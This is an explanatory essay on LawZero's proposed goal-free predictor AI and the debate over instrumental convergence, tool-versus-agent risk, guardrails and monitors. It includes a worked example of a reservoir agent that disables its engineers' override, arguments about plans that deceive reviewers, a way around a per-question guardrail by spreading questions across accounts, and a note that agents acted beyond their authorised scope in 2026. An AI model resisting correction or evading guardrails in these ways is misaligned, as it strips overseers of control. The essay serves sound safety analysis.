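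A small version of the Predictor could test some of these assumptions, even if it were less capable than the leading systems. Researchers could train it on an artificial world in which they know every fact, fill the data with biased reports, and let some of its forecasts influence what happens next. They could then check whether its forecasts match the facts rather than the reports, and whether it uses them to steer events. Failure in such a simple world would be strong evidence against the design, though success would not show that the method works at full scale.

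## How much of the risk from AI would remain if systems only predicted?

Suppose LawZero succeeds, and its Predictor forecasts better than any person and has no preference about what happens. The Predictor would lack the motive that the best-known argument for the danger of advanced AI relies on. But people would still decide what to ask it, what to do with the answers and which other programs to connect it to.

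### Why almost any goal makes survival useful

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm. He expected any sufficiently advanced system to develop drives to improve itself, protect itself and its goals from interference, and acquire resources, unless its designers deliberately counteracted these drives.

Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with a final goal. The thesis is that the same few instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, keeps that goal and has more computers. These things would also help a machine whose goal is to count sand or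 cure diseases.

Even an agent with a modest goal may keep acquiring resources. Bostrom considers an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could count them again in case it had made a mistake, and then test its method of counting. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if no other action has a higher expected utility, the agent will keep checking and acquiring resources to check with.

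Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and a program that can copy itself need not protect any particular copy. He thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. For example, most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

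The argument depends on the system having a final goal. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has an 80% chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and a 10% chance if someone switches it off. If success is worth U more than failure, staying on is worth 0.8U − 0.1U = 0.7U more than being off. This difference is positive for any goal, as long as U is positive. For a system with no final goal, U is zero and so is the difference. Such a system can still predict that running longer would get more sand counted, but that prediction gives it no reason to keep running.

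The argument also applies if answering questions becomes a final goal. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an oracle that fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions, which take little time or computation to answer. A predictor whose goal was a low average error in future would have similar reasons to seek computers and easy questions. LawZero's rule against rewarding a predictor for the effects of its forecasts is meant to keep it from acquiring such a goal.

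AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in 2026, which is evidence about goal-directed systems rather than about systems that only predict.

### Questions with dangerous answers

A predictor without goals would have no preference about whether its answers helped a poisoner. LawZero's guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the predicted chance of harm too much, but Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor. Bengio told Wiblin that the guarantee covers harm the AI does "of its own accord", and that someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity could remove the guardrail.

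Restricting a system to outputting only probabilities does not greatly limit what people can learn from it. Someone with a list of a million chemical compounds could ask whether the most poisonous one is in the first half of the list, then ask the same question about whichever half contains it, and so on. If the answers are reliable, twenty questions are enough to find it, because 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million.

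A guardrail that checked each question separately might miss a pattern across them. LawZero's Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so the scaffold would have to record what each user had asked and include that record when estimating the risk. A user could still spread the questions over several accounts, and anyone who stole a copy of the Predictor could run it without the scaffold.

### Plans that nobody can check

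Karnofsky had proposed that a tool AI should recommend actions and leave people to carry them out. Yudkowsky's response, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued that this protects people only if they can understand the recommendation. The chess computer Deep Blue could tell its operators to move a pawn, but its reason was a tree of billions of possible moves. Yudkowsky also imagined a system that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when nobody can confirm how the protein will fold. (Biologists can now check the fold with AlphaFold or in a laboratory. It would be much harder to check the protein's effects on patients over ten years.)

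Telling the system to make its plans understandable can cause other problems. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The system tells him, accurately, that he will soon die of it. He kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong adds that dangerous plans would not look dangerous. A plan that would kill all humans might consist of funding a certain laboratory, emailing a politician and typing a series of commands, so people would have to rely on the system's summary to judge it. If the designers scored summaries by whether people later agreed that they were good, the system could get a high score by altering people's minds.

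Armstrong also points out that people would abandon a plan that began by killing Abdul and then Beatrice. A system that looked for plans likely to succeed would therefore tend to choose ones that nobody would want to stop until it was too late.

Many good plans would also involve the system itself, because it may be the most powerful resource its users have. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong argued that for almost any goal, the best plan a tool could find would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. One commenter replied that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. But a tool told to suggest one plan and stop can obey and still suggest a plan that includes building an agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the same objection to LawZero's design, using the example question "How can cancer be cured?"

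Much of this argument depends on how the system scores its plans. If it scores a plan by what would happen if people carried it out, an appealing but misleading summary doesn't raise the score. But if it scores its whole output by what happens after people read it, misleading them can raise the score, just as the forecaster in the failing bank example could improve hers by starting a run. LawZero's training is meant to exclude the second kind of scoring, so Armstrong's warnings about deception apply less strongly to its Predictor.

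A plan can be dangerous even if the system describes it honestly. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a speaker called John says the problem lies in the "raw difficulty of the search", though people look for it in the AI that decides or acts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 plans would achieve something very ambitious and only 10 of them are harmless. Reviewers who approve every harmless plan and catch 90% of the harmful ones will approve 10 harmless plans and 99 harmful ones, so about nine in ten of the plans they approve are harmful. For an easier task, where 900 of the 1,000 plans are harmless, the same reviewers will approve 900 harmless plans and 10 harmful ones, so about one in a hundred is harmful.

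The reviewers could ask an honest predictor how likely each plan was to kill anyone. If that allowed them to catch 99.9% of the harmful plans for the ambitious task, they would approve about one harmful plan along with the 10 harmless ones. But if they asked only about deaths, they would also approve a plan that killed nobody and left people with no say in their own lives. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore weaker against an honest predictor than against a planner that is trying to get its plans adopted, but it still applies wherever people don't know what to ask.

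### Turning a predictor into an agent

A short program can turn a predictor into an agent without changing the predictor. The program repeats these steps:

1. List the actions that are available.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each outcome would be after each action.
3. Score each action with a utility function that somebody has supplied.
4. Carry out the action with the highest score.
5. Record what happened and start again.

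If h is the record so far and Q is the predictor, the program chooses the action

a* = arg max<sub>a</sub> Σ Q(o | h, do(a)) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

Karnofsky had written out a similar program for his tool, except that it ended by reporting the best action instead of carrying it out.

Suppose this program controls the gate of a reservoir before a wet spring. The predictor estimates a 5% chance of a flood and a 60% chance of a summer drought if the program releases water now. If it holds the water, the chances are 20% for a flood and 10% for a drought. The table shows the expected utility of each action for three people who might supply the utility function.

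| Who supplies the utilities | Flood | Drought | Release | Hold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Townspeople | −100 | −10 | −11 | −21 | Release |
| Growers | −20 | −50 | −31 | −9 | Hold |
| A saboteur | +100 | 0 | 5 | 20 | Hold |

The predictor gives all three the same forecasts. The agent's goal is in U, which may be a single line of the program, and replacing that line changes the goal.

The instrumental goals that Omohundro described can now appear. Suppose the growers' program decides to hold the water, but the engineers have a remote override and will use it to release the water three times in ten. The expected utility of holding falls to 0.7 × (−9) + 0.3 × (−31) = −15.6. Disabling the override would restore it to −9, so the program does so if that action is available. Nobody programmed it to resist correction, and the predictor only supplied an accurate forecast of what disabling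 the override would do.

An agent built this way has some advantages over one whose goals, if any, lie somewhere in a network's internal numbers. People can read the utility function, remove the override from the list of actions, or add a rule that rejects any action that is too risky, though they might forget to do so.

Bengio described a version of this loop to Wiblin, in which the program would get an estimate of how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Suppose one action has a 90% chance of achieving the user's goal and a 95% chance of being safe, while another has a 60% chance of success and a 99.9% chance of being safe. If success and safety are independent, the chance of getting both is about 86% for the first action and 60% for the second. A program that picked the action with the higher combined chance would accept a 5% risk of harm, so it should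 reject every action that is too risky before comparing the rest.

Bengio said that the mathematics behind the Predictor could also be used to show that an agent built on it is safe. LawZero's July paper did not extend its guarantee to such agents, so that claim still needs a published argument.

The loop would also be slow, since ten possible actions at each of six steps make a million sequences to compare. If developers instead trained a network to pick good actions directly, the goal would move from the readable program into the network.

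### Mistakes, and who gets the forecasts

Bengio and colleagues also exclude harm from honest mistakes, which a predictor may make because it has too little data or computing power. Such mistakes could become more dangerous if everyone relied on the same predictor. Suppose 500 towns each face a serious flood, and each has its own forecaster with a 2% chance of missing it. If the forecasters' mistakes are independent, about ten towns will get no warning. If all 500 towns use one predictor and its mistake affects them all, there is a 98% chance that every town gets a warning and a 2% chance that none does. The average number of towns without a warning is still ten, but neighbouring towns can help ten places much more easily than anyone can help 500.

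Accurate forecasts can also do harm when only a few people have them. A grain merchant who knew two months early that the harvest would fail could buy up farmers' stores at ordinary prices. A government that could forecast who would organise a protest could arrest them beforehand. The merchant and the government could both do this using a system with no goals of its own, and a more accurate system would help them more.

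The table lists the main risks, including some from earlier sections.

| Risk | Does the predictor need its own goals? | What changes if it has none |
|---|---|---|
| It resists shutdown | Yes | It has no reason to resist unless someone adds a loop |
| It deceives people to get what it wants | Yes | It has no motive, though its mistakes can still mislead |
| Its published forecast causes a disaster | No | It does not favour the disaster but can still cause it |
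| Someone asks it for harmful knowledge | No | Nothing, unless a guardrail withholds the answer |
| People follow a plan with effects they missed | No | They can get honest answers about effects they ask about |
| Someone builds an agent around it | No | The person who builds the agent supplies the goal |
| It makes an honest mistake | No | Its mistakes do not serve a hidden aim |
| A few people control its forecasts | No | Nothing |
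| Other companies build dangerous agents | No | It can check those agents if their owners allow it |

Because the risks differ in size, most of the danger could disappear even though most of the rows are marked "no". A superhuman system that successfully resisted shutdown might leave people no chance to correct their mistake.

### Would companies choose a predictor over an agent?

The last row is the basis of a common objection, that goal-free AI could work perfectly and make little difference because companies would still build agents. Agents save their users time, as Branwen argued, and *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* points out that most software already acts without asking for approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture automatically because asking the driver each time would take more effort than it was worth. Bengio himself called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible",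 as Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*.

Bengio answers that a predictor can make other companies' agents safer. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that if society builds agents despite the risks, it should at least use a trustworthy predictor as a guardrail. Companies already use AI models to monitor their agents, so they could replace those monitors with such a predictor and keep the agents.

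Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and the guardrail stops 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 1% of the others. About one harmful action gets through every ten days, compared with 100 without the guardrail. But the guardrail also stops about 100 harmless actions a day. A company that loses customers to these interruptions will be tempted to raise the level of risk at which the guardrail stops an action. The competition that leads companies to build agents would then also weaken the guardrail.

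A predictor could also inform policy. Governments could ask what would probably happen if they limited the training of new systems, or if one country kept to a treaty and another broke it. Two rivals might both accept forecasts from a system that had no stake in the answer, provided each could check how the other had trained it. Such forecasts could resolve a dispute about where a race to build agents would lead, but they could not dissuade a government that understood the risk and accepted it.

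Wiblin asked Bengio why companies were not investing in his method if it might produce more capable systems as well as more honest ones. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies were concentrating on small improvements to their current methods because competition was fierce. Wiblin suggested that a company falling behind might have more reason to gamble on something different, and Bengio thought this plausible. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, and a full-scale version would cost billions.

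The guardrail is a good answer to the claim that a predictor would be useless in a world of agents. It does less to answer the worry that such a world would still be dangerous, because the people who run the agents would decide whether to use the guardrail and how strictly to apply it.

### What Bengio, Yudkowsky and the sceptics expect

In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" and that he was very confident people could build AI without hidden goals. He also worried that his own method could become "a tool of domination", and said that LawZero had appointed a board partly to help prevent that. By April he thought that a small group using AI to seize power was probably a more likely catastrophe than losing control of AI, partly because he now saw a way to avoid losing control. He proposed a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely,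 share the benefits and not use it to dominate one another.

Bengio sounded more urgent in a later CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He called for a halt to developing ever more capable systems and said LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals so its work could have an effect sooner. Even if researchers solved the technical problem, he said, people might still use powerful AI against each other for wealth, power or hatred.

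Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone will build a powerful predictor without goals. In 2012 Yudkowsky accepted that an AI which only suggested plans might turn out to be the right approach, but he thought that designing one safely would take much the same expertise as designing a safe agent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares call for an international halt to work on superhuman AI, and in a supplement to the book they claim that training for pure prediction would probably produce steering eventually. If they are right, the risks marked "yes" in the table would return as predictors became more capable.

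In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) respond to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on behalf of their company Mechanize, which works on automating jobs. They complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text to respond to. The claim about steering is at least specific enough to test on small predictors, although Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that steering would appear only in much more capable ones.

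Other sceptics think the fear comes from projecting human drives onto machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people confuse intelligence with a desire for dominance because evolution gave humans both. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. They see less reason to expect the selfishness that natural selection favours, because developers can select for obedience, but they agree that AIs which reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) also dismisses Omohundro's argument. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has said he doesn't think today's systems pose catastrophic risks, according to Goldman.

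Pinker's point supports LawZero's project, because if intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, designers might be able to leave that desire out. It is a weaker reply to Omohundro and Bostrom, whose argument doesn't assume that machines have human drives. Bostrom warns against that assumption, citing magazine covers on which an alien carries off a woman, as if aliens would share human sexual desires. The growers' program disabled the override because doing so improved its score, which required no desire for power.

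The objection that people are projecting human drives onto machines is also weaker for language models than it was for the machines imagined in 2007, because language models may pick up those drives from the human text they learn to imitate.
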